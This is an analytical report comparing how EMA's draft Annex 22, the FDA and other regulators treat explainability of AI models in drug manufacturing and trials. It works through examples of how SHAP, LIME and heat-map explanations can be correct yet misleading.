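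The reviewer in clause 8.2 judges whether an explanation is plausible. The earlier tablet model responded only to the press, but moisture is a relevant and appropriate feature for predicting dissolution. The reviewer would therefore probably pass the explanation that wrongly attributes the model's output to moisture and challenge the one that correctly attributes it to press B.

The draft is much stricter about performance than about explanations. Under section 4, a company defines its metrics and acceptance criteria before testing starts, and a process expert is responsible for the criteria. Section 8 has no acceptance criterion for features, does not specify who should review them, and does not ask anyone to write down in advance which features the model should use. A reviewer who sees the heat map first can probably think of a reason why the marked area matters. The draft would allow a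 careful company to list the expected features in the test plan before running the model.

The company can also choose the method and its settings, such as LIME's kernel width. Different choices can produce different numbers, any of which would be acceptable as a record of a contributing feature.

Even the word "feature" is unclear. The draft's glossary defines it as a pattern in data "that can be reduced to a simpler higher-level representation". In its consultation response, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) called this definition abstract and ambiguous, and proposed "an individual measurable property or characteristic" that serves as an input to the model. The choice of definition matters for images. In the glossary's sense, a feature of a vial image would be something like a thin dark line, but a heat map marks only a place, such as the neck of the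 vial. If the neck contains both a crack and a reflection, the heat map doesn't show which of them the model responded to. Under ISPE's definition, the features of an image could be its pixels, which are easy to record but mean little to a reviewer.

### What the other clauses can catch

Most of the protection in the draft comes from clauses that have nothing to do with explanations:

| Clause | What the company does | When | Standard to meet |
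|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 3.2 | Describes the task, the inputs and their subgroups | Before testing | A process expert answers for the description |
| 4.2, 4.3 | Sets acceptance criteria | Before testing | At least the performance of the process the model replaces |
| 6 | Keeps test data away from the people who train the model | Before and during testing | Access controls and an audit trail |
| 8.1, 8.2 | Records and reviews contributing features | During testing and approval | "Relevant and appropriate" features |
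| 9.1 | Logs the model's confidence in each output | During testing | None |
| 9.2 | Sets a confidence threshold | For routine use | An "appropriate" threshold |
| 10.3, 10.4 | Monitors performance and drift in the inputs | Routine use | Metrics that the company defines |
| 3.3, 10.5 | Monitors and records human review, if it has tested the model less | Routine use | The same as for any other manual process |

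Testing the tablet model on subgroups could reveal its fault without an explanation module. Suppose the company tests it on 1,000 good batches, 950 from press A and 50 from press B, and the two presses are in fact identical. The model predicts 85% dissolution for every press A batch and 75% for every press B batch. With a limit of 80%, it passes 95% of the good batches overall, which may look acceptable, but none of those from press B. The draft gives equipment as an example of how to divide the data, so a company that followed the example would find the fault.

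This works only for subgroups that somebody thought to define. It also fails when the test data share a flaw with the training data. For example, a company might photograph its cracked vials on a laboratory bench and its good ones on the production line. A model could then learn to recognise the bench lighting instead of the cracks. Even if the company followed section 6 fully, with locked test data, separate staff and different physical vials, the model would still score close to 100%, because the lighting differs in the same way in both sets. Clause 5.1, on representative test data, should prevent this, provided somebody notices the difference. If nobody does, the feature review is probably the last chance to find the fault before the model is put into use. The missing check on faithfulness matters most here, because the performance figures all look fine and the reviewer has only the explanation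 to judge by.

Clause 4.3 requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. This can be hard to meet because the company has to know that performance, and Drapeau argues that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating. ISPE raised a different difficulty, that AI may change the process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible.

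Even with a known baseline, the test has to be large enough. Suppose human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials and the model catches 92 out of 100 in the test. The 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 85% to 96%, so the model could well be worse than the inspectors. If it catches 920 out of 1,000, the interval is about 90.2% to 93.5%, which is just enough to show that it does better. Clause 5.2 calls for adequate statistical confidence in every subgroup as well as overall, so rare defects could need many test vials.

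Section 9 covers the model's confidence in its outputs. If a classifier gives one vial a 97% chance of being cracked and another 55%, the company might let it reject the first and mark the second "undecided" for a person to check. Under the draft, companies should consider such a flag when confidence is very low. But a confidence score can mislead much as an explanation can. It is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of its outputs with 90% confidence are right. The draft has no calibration test. The model that learned the bench lighting could also be 99% confident and wrong about a cracked vial on the production line.

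### Errors that show only in routine use

Clause 10.4 calls for regular monitoring of whether the inputs still resemble those the company described and tested. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari shows why this matters with the example of a client's tool that read reports of manufacturing deviations and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated all of one site's deviations medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The model gave low scores to reports that lacked words such as "sterile", although some of the deviations should have been rated high risk.

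This is one consultant's account of one client, but it shows a limit of local explanations as well as of human review. The low scores came from the absence of the word "sterile", and LIME can't give a weight to a missing word because it only switches off words that are in the text. For a packaging deviation, it would have highlighted words that were present, and the reviewer might have found them sensible. Testing by site would have been more likely to expose the problem.

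Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply when a model only gives input to a human decision and the company has tested it less for that reason. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk and on how well the company tested the model, the operator may have to check every output. Pharmaceutical Online describes this as replacing some testing with more monitoring of people, and considers the monitoring harder because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

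Neither clause mentions explanations. A company may show its operators a heat map with each output, but the draft doesn't require it, and doing so doesn't reduce the testing required. The text doesn't support a vendor's claim that a module can replace testing or the monitoring of operators. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether explanations help operators catch errors.

ISPE considered clause 10.5 too prescriptive. It suggested that automated monitoring could flag anomalies to experts, who would review outputs only when necessary. The deviation case gives this some support, because comparing the outputs in bulk revealed an error that approving them one at a time did not.

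### What the industry said

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Some presumably deal with section 8, but the main public dispute has been about which models companies may use.

ISPE comments on the draft almost line by line and proposes changes to clauses on either side of section 8, but none to section 8 itself. Apart from its new definition of "feature", the most relevant change it suggests is to either delete the glossary entry on deep learning or mention deep learning in the main text, perhaps under explainability. The lack of changes to section 8 is a little surprising, because ISPE generally argues that the annex should set out what regulators want and let industry decide how to achieve it. It asked the drafters to remove the example metrics from clause 4.1 because companies might treat even examples as prescriptive. The same objection would apply to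 SHAP and LIME in clause 8.1, but ISPE did not raise it. Perhaps its members already use these methods or found the clause easy to satisfy.

ISPE wanted to allow generative, probabilistic and continuously learning models in critical applications if companies could justify them by risk. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, and pointed to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact. At a meeting with EMA in February 2026, trade associations including EFPIA, which represents research-based drug companies, asked for a more flexible approach, with room for language models in critical uses. In *LFF’s Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, the Finnish research consortium LifeFactFuture opposed blanket bans and asked for case-by-case evaluation. The data integrity group of ECA, an association for GMP professionals,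 also commented, according to ECA's *Data Integrity & IT Compliance Group Developments September through December 2025*.

Many respondents also wanted a section on training data and bias. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) asked Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, about the comments. Cuddy said respondents consistently wanted clarity on how to show that training data are representative and how to manage bias. Such a section might help more with the bench-lighting problem than section 8 does, because the company would have to look for the flaw in the data before training.

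### The workshop and the final text

EMA held a workshop on the draft on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts gave presentations in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group met in private on the second. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions that EMA sent to the experts. Most of them concern guardrails, which are controls placed around a model to prevent, detect or contain bad outputs. For example, EMA asked how reliably guardrails can stop a language model's fabricated data from affecting manufacturing, and how much human oversight is still necessary when they are in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

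EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics for speakers from EFPIA, ISPE and the Parenteral Drug Association: regulatory pathways, technical reliability, human oversight, validation, compliance limits and cybersecurity. Explainability is not among them. The event page includes transparency among the principles that EMA hoped to identify, but the workshop's questions do not mention feature attribution. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, which does not seem to be public yet.

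The draft's exclusion of generative AI may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a trade news item, describes EMA as reassessing its position, but EMA itself says only that it is "still considering the implications" of the consultation. Cuddy told O'Connell that the drafters had to decide whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider its impact on patients and products and how companies can reduce the risks.

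If generative models do come into scope, section 8 will be hard to apply as written. A company knows which decision it has to explain when a model chooses between "accept" and "reject", but a ten-paragraph investigation report contains no single decision to explain. Drapeau warns that a language model can always produce a plausible account of its answer, whether or not that account matches the computation. He thinks a plausible account can be worse for a regulator than no explanation if it creates confidence that the evidence doesn't support. The SHAP chart that wrongly identifies moisture as the cause can do the same, so the drafters would have reason to address faithfulness even if they excluded language models.

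Publication of the final annex has slipped a little. In February 2026 EMA expected it by the end of the year. Under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors are to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, in parallel with the revised Annex 11 and documentation chapter. By June, publication was expected in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting of EMA and the national medicines agencies. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November. The same minutes record a plan to align it with forthcoming general guidance on good machine-learning practice, which could give the drafters another chance to revise section 8.

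## What do the FDA and other medicines regulators ask for?

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, mainly wants companies to show how well a model performs in a defined role, and its draft guidance on AI names no explanation method. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) prefers interpretable models and expects companies that use a black box to explain its outputs with methods such as SHAP or LIME. Neither agency has set a test for whether such explanations are faithful to the model.

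### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers laboratory studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and safety monitoring, but not drug discovery or internal tasks, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patients, drug quality or study results. At the end of June 2026, FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still listed the guidance as a draft, and even final FDA guidance is not legally binding.

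The FDA wants evidence that a model is credible, meaning that people have grounds to trust its performance in one particular context of use. A company gathers the evidence in seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how the company will use its output, and what other evidence bears on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
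4. Plan how to establish credibility, with more work for riskier models.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any deviations from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the company answered the question wrongly. The company rates the two independently, and model risk rises with either. Opacity is not a factor, so a neural network and a five-input linear formula carry the same model risk if they are used in the same role.

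### Two examples of model risk

The FDA works through the first three steps for two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. Some participants turned out to be at low risk, and the sponsor now wants to use a model to identify such participants from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that they can go home after dosing. The decision would rest on the model alone, so its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

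Drug B is an injectable medicine in multidose vials, and its manufacturer wants an AI camera system to check the fill level of every vial. The consequence of an error is again high, because a badly filled vial can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the fill volume in a sample from each batch before release. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

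The sample measurement lowers the risk without any change to the model. A company that finds its black box hard to justify can likewise add independent evidence instead of an explanation. How much this protects patients depends on the kind of error. Suppose 20 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the camera system misses them all. A random sample of 50 vials will contain none of the 20 about 90% of the time. The sample would reveal a filling machine that had drifted across the whole batch, but the "low" rating seems generous for rare faults.

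### What the FDA means by transparency

The FDA accepts that it can be difficult to understand how a complex model reaches its conclusions. Its answer is "methodological transparency", which includes describing in the submission how the company developed the model. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for the inputs, architecture, features and parameters, the reasons for choosing that type of model, and the origin and handling of the data. This information would show an assessor how the sponsor built the Drug A model, but not why its output led to a particular participant being sent home.

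The evidence about outputs is statistical, and the FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate. Suppose the test data for Drug A include 60 participants who had the reaction, and the model flags all 60. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 94%, so the model could miss one such participant in 17. To narrow the interval, the sponsor would need data from more participants who had the reaction, because explaining the 60 correct predictions would not change it.

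When a person makes or approves the decision, the FDA recommends evaluating the "human-AI team", not only the model. Their performance can differ a lot. If the camera system catches 95 of 100 underfilled vials, and an operator who reviews the rejects wrongly overrules ten of them, the team catches only 85. An explanation module on the operator's screen would presumably be part of the team under test. Fewer wrong decisions could justify including it, though the FDA does not prescribe a design for such a test.

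If the evidence turns out to be too weak in step 7, the FDA says the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, train on more data, put controls around the model, change the type of model, or narrow or abandon the context of use. An explanation module might count as a control, but the FDA doesn't mention one. The agency declines to endorse any particular AI technique, so this omission doesn't mean it rejects explanations.

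### When EMA accepts a black box

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) sets out the agency's current thinking on AI use from the discovery of medicines to safety monitoring. Section 2.5.5 covers interpretability and explainability.

EMA prefers transparent models because they support fairness and accountability and help to prevent bias. It also acknowledges that several of the best-performing architectures are opaque. A company may use an opaque model if it can show that transparent models have "unsatisfactory performance or robustness". In practice, this means also building an interpretable model and keeping its results.

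EMA does not define "unsatisfactory". Suppose a neural network catches 95% of cracked vials and a decision tree catches 93%. If the company set its requirement at 90%, the tree is satisfactory. On a strict reading, the company should then use the tree, even though it misses two more of every hundred cracked vials. If the requirement were 94%, the tree would fall short and the network would be acceptable. EMA encourages companies to define such thresholds beforehand, so the choice of model can depend on a number the company sets itself.

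A company that does use a black box should support it with:

- a general rationale for using the model;
- details of the architecture and of how the developers tuned it;
- the training, tuning and test results;
- a plan, made in advance, for monitoring the model and managing the risks of its opacity.

EMA also recommends discussing the model in detail with the agency through either scientific advice or qualification, which is EMA's review of a method for a specific use.

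EMA also says companies should use explainable-AI methods "whenever possible" so that people can review and monitor black-box models. Companies should provide SHAP or LIME analyses for the model as a whole and for individual outputs during routine use. This goes further than draft Annex 22, under which companies record contributing features only during testing. For image models, EMA suggests heat maps to verify that the model takes its features from relevant parts of the image.

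As in the draft annex, the reviewer judges only whether an explanation is plausible. EMA calls SHAP and LIME analyses "explainability metrics", but these analyses don't measure how good an explanation is. EMA seems aware that an explanation can differ from the computation behind it, but it does not ask companies to measure the difference. Its glossary defines interpretability as the ability to trace a system's exact behaviour, and explainability as the ability to provide "often indirect" forms of explanation.

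(The glossary is also a likely source of the definition of "feature" that ISPE criticised in draft Annex 22, since the wording is the same. The FDA's definition, a measurable property of an object or event, is close to the one ISPE proposed instead.)

EMA also asks for evidence of performance. It says companies should test models for high-risk or high-impact uses on newly collected data that represent the future context of use, particularly opaque models intended for late-stage clinical trials. Such a test would probably expose the fault in the vial model that learned to recognise the lighting on a laboratory bench, because the new images would come from the production line.

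### The joint principles and safety monitoring

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA issued ten joint principles of good AI practice in drug development. The FDA says developers "can consider" them, so they create no new requirements. Under one principle, developers consider interpretability and explainability along with predictive performance. Under another, they assess the performance of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. The principles leave companies to decide what to do when the more accurate model is harder to interpret.

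Both agencies give companies more freedom in safety monitoring. EMA does not allow a model to keep learning during a pivotal trial, but it does allow this while a model sorts adverse event reports, as long as the company validates and monitors the model. Explanations are then harder to preserve because the company would have to save every version of the model. In the US, companies generally keep their safety-monitoring procedures in-house and show them to inspectors on request, so the FDA allows them to complete the seven steps without consulting it first.

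The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings regulators and companies together to write recommendations, has a working group on AI in pharmacovigilance. The group treats explainability as one part of transparency, alongside information about how a system works and how well it performs. Its recommendations aren't binding.

### AIM-NASH: an AI tool that both agencies have qualified

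AIM-NASH, made by the US company PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. It was the subject of EMA's first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. In December 2025, FDA qualified it as the agency's first AI drug development tool (FDA, 2025).

MASH trials use biopsy scores to decide who can enrol and whether the treatment worked. Pathologists grade four features: fat, inflammation, ballooning (swollen liver cells) and fibrosis (scarring). They often disagree, so trials commonly use two readers and a third to settle disputes. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers a use in which a single pathologist reviews the AI tool's scores and accepts or rejects each one. In the US, pathologists also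 review the tool's output, along with the entire slide, according to *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials* (Becker's Hospital Review).

The tool works in two stages. One group of neural networks labels the pixels of the slide image as fat, inflammation and so on, and the software can display these labels as coloured overlays. A second group of networks turns the pattern of labels into scores. Because the scores are based on the same labels that the overlays show, the overlays are not post-hoc explanations, even though they look like heat maps. If the first stage fails to label a patch of scar tissue, the patch is missing from both the overlay and the input to the scoring networks.

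The overlays therefore accurately show what enters the second stage, but not how the scoring networks weigh it. A pathologist can see all the tissue the tool labelled as fibrosis and still not know why it assigned stage 3 rather than stage 2.

PathAI tested the overlays separately. For each feature, three liver pathologists examined 160 frames, each half a millimetre across, and judged whether the overlay had missed or overmarked anything. The company required the lower end of the confidence interval for each success rate to be above 85%. The success rates were 94–97% for fat, inflammation and fibrosis, but 87% for ballooning, with an interval of 83% to 91%, which missed the target. This was largely because one pathologist counted some cells as ballooned that neither the other two nor the model recognised. EMA concluded that the study had formally failed, but accepted the overlays because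 a pathologist also reads the slide.

This tested whether the overlays match what experts see in the tissue. It is still much stricter than the feature review in draft Annex 22, because PathAI set a numerical target that it could have missed.

In the main study, which covered 1,501 cases from completed trials, pathologists also rated how useful the overlays were for reviewing a score. They were neutral 40–50% of the time. They found the ballooning overlay useful or very useful 44% of the time, compared with 35–38% for the others, even though it missed its accuracy target. They may have preferred it because ballooning is so hard to score by eye. The ratings don't measure whether the overlays helped anyone catch an error.

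The same study compared scores with those of an expert panel. The numbers are weighted kappas, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Feature | One pathologist without AI | AIM-NASH alone | AIM-NASH with a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

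AIM-NASH agreed with the panel much better than individual pathologists did on inflammation and ballooning, and about as well as they did on fat and fibrosis. Adding a pathologist to the tool changed agreement very little, and the biggest gain was 0.017, for fibrosis.

The workflow explains much of this. A pathologist whose score differs from the tool's by one point is supposed to accept the tool's score. Only a difference of two points or more sends the slide to a second pathologist, and if the two can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final. In the study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in 0.3–1.8%. At those rates, in 1,000 biopsies the tool's score for a given feature would stand in about 150 to 220 cases where the pathologist preferred a neighbouring score, and the pathologist could challenge it in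 3 to 18 cases.

PathAI set this rule because individual pathologists are inconsistent, and letting them adjust every score would bring back the variation that the tool is meant to remove. But trials also measure success in single stages. A phase 3 trial of the MASH drug resmetirom, for example, counted an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage as a response if disease activity had not worsened. A reviewer who has to accept one-stage differences can't correct an error large enough to turn a non-responder into a responder, however good the overlay is.

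EMA based its decision mostly on performance. When PathAI rescanned the same slides, the tool gave the same score 93–96% of the time at one site and 85–91% of the time across three sites. Pairs of pathologists agreed only 45–70% of the time. In three of the four cross-site results, agreement was not significantly above the 85% target, but EMA largely accepted the company's argument that these results were still better than manual reading. The qualification covers only the locked version of the tool, used with one model of slide scanner. Drug companies that use the tool must document any later changes in their own marketing applications.

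### What the FDA faulted in its April 2026 warning letter

The FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. The FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), is dated 2 April and has a section headed "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing".

The company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA cited it for failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance, which violated the rule that makes the quality control unit responsible for approving specifications and procedures. The FDA did not object to the use of AI itself.

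The agency also described "overreliance" on AI. The company had shipped drugs without process validation, the required evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. When investigators pointed this out, the owner said the AI agent had never told her it was necessary. If the company resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for manufacturing compliance.

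Besides the problem with AI, inspectors found many others, including insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that earlier AI-related warning letters dealt with whether an AI system was a medical device. In the firm's view, the Purolea letter suggests that the FDA is now looking at how drug makers use AI in production and quality work.

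The letter does not mention explanations, and they probably would not have helped. An AI agent could have given a good reason for every line of every procedure without mentioning process validation. The company needed a reviewer who knew the rules independently of the AI.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, sets transparency and oversight requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that users can interpret and overrule the output, and must help users stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

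Most models in this field fall outside those duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include medicines manufacturing, and medicines law is not among the product laws that can make a system high-risk. A vial inspection model is therefore not high-risk merely because a drug maker uses it. The Act also exempts systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. It can, however, apply to software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that calculates a patient's dose. EMA's qualification of AIM-NASH does not determine the tool's status under the Act.

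The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Explanations or evidence of performance

The three texts that bear most directly on drug makers differ mainly in what they ask for beyond test results:

| | FDA draft guidance | EMA reflection paper | Draft Annex 22 |
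|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for interpretable models | None | Yes, unless they perform unsatisfactorily | None |
| Explanation methods named | None | SHAP, LIME, heat maps | SHAP, LIME, heat maps |
| Explanations of single outputs in routine use | Not requested | Whenever possible | Not requested |
| Performance standard | Set by the company according to risk, with confidence intervals | Preferably thresholds set in advance | At least as good as the process replaced |
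| People working with the model | Test the human-AI team | Include users' experience in the evaluation | Monitor operators if the model has had less testing |
| Test of faithfulness | None | None | None |

The FDA's approach has the advantage of setting a requirement that a company can fail, because a confidence interval can be too wide, whereas almost any SHAP chart would satisfy a request for one. However, an explanation might reveal a fault that good test results hide, such as the vial model's reliance on the bench lighting. EMA sensibly asks for both kinds of evidence, but it gives companies no way to tell whether the explanation deserves any weight.

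The two approaches could also conflict. A company might show its reviewers a SHAP chart with every output, as EMA suggests, and then find in the team test the FDA recommends that they approve more wrong outputs with the chart than without it. The company would then have good reason to remove the chart from the reviewers' screens and keep it for data scientists and investigators. EMA's wording seems to allow this, because EMA wants explanations for "review and monitoring" but does not specify who should read them.

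## Why can an explanation be computed correctly and still mislead?

An attribution method measures something specific about the core model, which is often not what the reviewer wants to know. For example, if a chart gives inlet temperature a SHAP value of +6, that is the temperature's share of the difference between this batch's prediction and a reference prediction. The reviewer may conclude that the temperature caused a defect, or that lowering it would improve the prediction. Neither has to be true, even if the software calculated the value correctly. Some methods also have more basic faults. Certain heat maps hardly depend on what the model has learned, and LIME can pick out different inputs each time it runs.

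### Correlated inputs

A fluid-bed dryer dries granules in a stream of hot air. Suppose a model predicts each batch's impurity score by doubling the inlet air temperature. The model also receives the product temperature but doesn't use it. In all the company's data, the two temperatures rise and fall together, degree for degree. In the batch under review, both are 3 degrees above average, so the score is 6 points above average.

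The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP fill in missing inputs differently, so they divide these 6 points differently:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Points above average, knowing neither temperature | 0 | 0 |
| Knowing only the inlet temperature | 6 | 6 |
| Knowing only the product temperature | 0 | 6 |
| Knowing both | 6 | 6 |
| **SHAP value of inlet temperature** | **6** | **3** |
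| **SHAP value of product temperature** | **0** | **3** |

The two versions give different results when the module has only the product temperature. The marginal version draws the missing inlet temperature from all past batches, so it averages out to normal and the score doesn't change. The conditional version draws only from batches whose product was also 3 degrees warm. Their inlet air was 3 degrees warm too, so the score rises by 6. Under the conditional version, whichever temperature comes first therefore gets all 6 points and the other gets none, so each averages 3 over the two orders.

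Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right one. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what happens when somebody sets one input by hand. Doing this breaks the input's usual link with the others, so the calculation should ignore that link. On this view, the SHAP software uses the right averages, although it uses them only for convenience.

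They also tested both versions on linear models, with simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and found the marginal version more accurate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test's design almost guaranteed that result. They defined the correct attribution as an input's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal SHAP gives for a linear model.

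Conditional SHAP instead measures how much learning the product temperature tells us about the model's likely output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that some researchers want this because it can expose a proxy. Suppose a model never uses the name of the production site but uses warehouse humidity, which differs from site to site. If the site is among the inputs to be explained, conditional SHAP can give it a share of the credit, while marginal SHAP gives it zero.

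In the dryer example, 6 and 0 are the faithful values. The values 3 and 3 are also correct by their own definition, but a reviewer would probably take them to mean that the model uses both temperatures. Sarpong and Commey advise anyone who reports Shapley values to name the version. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell which definition the chart uses.

Kumar and colleagues show that the conditional version's values can also change when somebody adds a redundant input, even if the model's predictions stay the same. If the company added an exhaust-air sensor that moved in step with the others, the three temperatures would get 2 points each. The inlet temperature's share would fall from 3 to 2 although nothing about the dryer or the predictions had changed.

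One remedy is to score correlated inputs as a group instead of dividing the credit among them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that scoring whole groups can succeed. In the dryer example, the two temperatures as a group get 6 points under either definition. However, the reviewer can no longer see which sensor the model uses, and somebody has to choose the groups.

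### Inputs that never occur together

The marginal version also has a weakness. To fill in the table, the module ran the model on batches with a warm product and average inlet air, a combination that does not occur in the company's data. This does no harm with such a simple formula, but a neural network could return almost anything for a combination missing from its training data.

If $t$ is the inlet temperature and $p$ is the product temperature, both in degrees above average, the model's score is $2t$ points above average. A second model that scores $7t - 5p$ would give identical predictions for every batch the company has made, because $t$ and $p$ were equal in all of them. For a batch 3 degrees above average, marginal SHAP attributes +6 points to inlet temperature and 0 to product temperature in the first model, but +21 and −15 in the second. A reviewer would conclude from the second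 model's chart that a warm product greatly reduces impurity.

The second chart is faithful to the formula, but it describes behaviour that never appears in a real batch. Conditional SHAP gives 3 and 3 for both models because it only uses combinations that occur. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. The conditional version requires a second model of how the inputs relate to each other, and the marginal version relies on the core model's answers to unfamiliar inputs. In their example, one input is the product of two others, so a module that changes one of the three and keeps the rest produces inconsistent values. A drug maker would create the same problem by adding the ratio of airflow to batch weight as an input alongside the two measurements.

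The +21 and −15 can still be useful, though. If the product sensor failed and read 3 degrees low, the second model's score would be wrong by 15 points, while the first model's would not change. A data scientist would want to know that before approval, but the same figures would probably mislead a reviewer who has only a minute to check a normal batch.

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so reassuring charts from a vendor are weak evidence by themselves.

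### What the module compares the batch with

The inlet temperature got +6 because the module compared it with the average of all past batches. Suppose the company had used only its failed batches as background data, and their inlet air had averaged 5 degrees above the overall average. The same temperature would then get −4. Both numbers are correct, but +6 helps explain why the batch's score is higher than usual, while −4 helps explain why it is lower than a typical failed batch's.

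Kumar and colleagues add that the average itself may be a strange thing to compare with. If half of a company's batches dissolve to 90% and half to 70%, a SHAP chart would start from the average of 80%, even though no batch dissolves to that level.

The background data also affect how much credit each input gets. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two independent inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2. Both are 2 in the case under review. If the first input is 2 in 90% of past cases and the second in only 10%, the first gets an attribution of 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues defend this result, which other researchers had considered a flaw, on the grounds that an unusual value does more to explain why the output differs from the average. Their defence seems right, but a reviewer who takes the chart to show how heavily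 the model weighs each input will wrongly conclude that it gives the second more weight.

LIME's explanations also depend on the reference values it substitutes when it switches off parts of the input. *GLIME* (2023) changed the reference and measured how far LIME's lists of most important features overlapped, using the Jaccard index (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either). The index stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. Two lists of five features that share four would score 0.67.

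### What drives the model and what causes the defect

Suppose that heat in the granules breaks down the drug and forms the impurity. The model uses the inlet temperature as a stand-in for the product temperature, and its predictions are good as long as the two temperatures move together. If the granules dried out early, they would heat up with no change in the inlet air, and the model would predict no extra impurity.

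The faithful explanation, 6 and 0, correctly identifies the input the model uses but leaves out the real cause. The less faithful explanation, 3 and 3, gives the real cause half the credit, but only by luck. An investigator needs the first explanation to learn why the model missed a bad batch, but can't rely on either to learn why the batch was bad.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real temperature in the dryer from the number fed into the model, and make causal claims only about the number. Their vocabulary can still confuse readers. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that "interventional", another name for the marginal version, refers to interventions on the prediction algorithm and leaves out how the inputs affect each other in the real world. It proposes a version that includes those effects, but the company would have to supply the causal knowledge, for example that the inlet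 air heats the product and not the other way round.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort out the different things people mean when they call an input irrelevant. Applied to the product temperature in the dryer, their categories give conflicting answers:

| Kind of relevance | Question about the product temperature | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the model's output change if only this input changes? | No |
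| Statistical, alone | Do batches with a warmer product have more impurity? | Yes |
| Statistical, given the other inputs | Does it add information once the inlet temperature is known? | No |
| Predictive | Would the best possible model do worse without it? | No |
| Causal | Would changing it in the dryer change the impurity? | Yes |

In this example, the inlet temperature also adds no information once the product temperature is known. A company that dropped every input redundant in this sense would drop both sensors and have no inputs left. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that people should not swap methods or benchmark them against each other unless they know they address the same kind of relevance. In a batch investigation, an attribution can at most provide a lead. Establishing a cause still requires examining the process or running an experiment on it.

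### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using an attribution to guess how a model would respond to a change can be no better than chance. Reviewers often make such guesses. They may take a positive value for compression force to mean that more force would raise the prediction, and a zero to mean that force doesn't matter.

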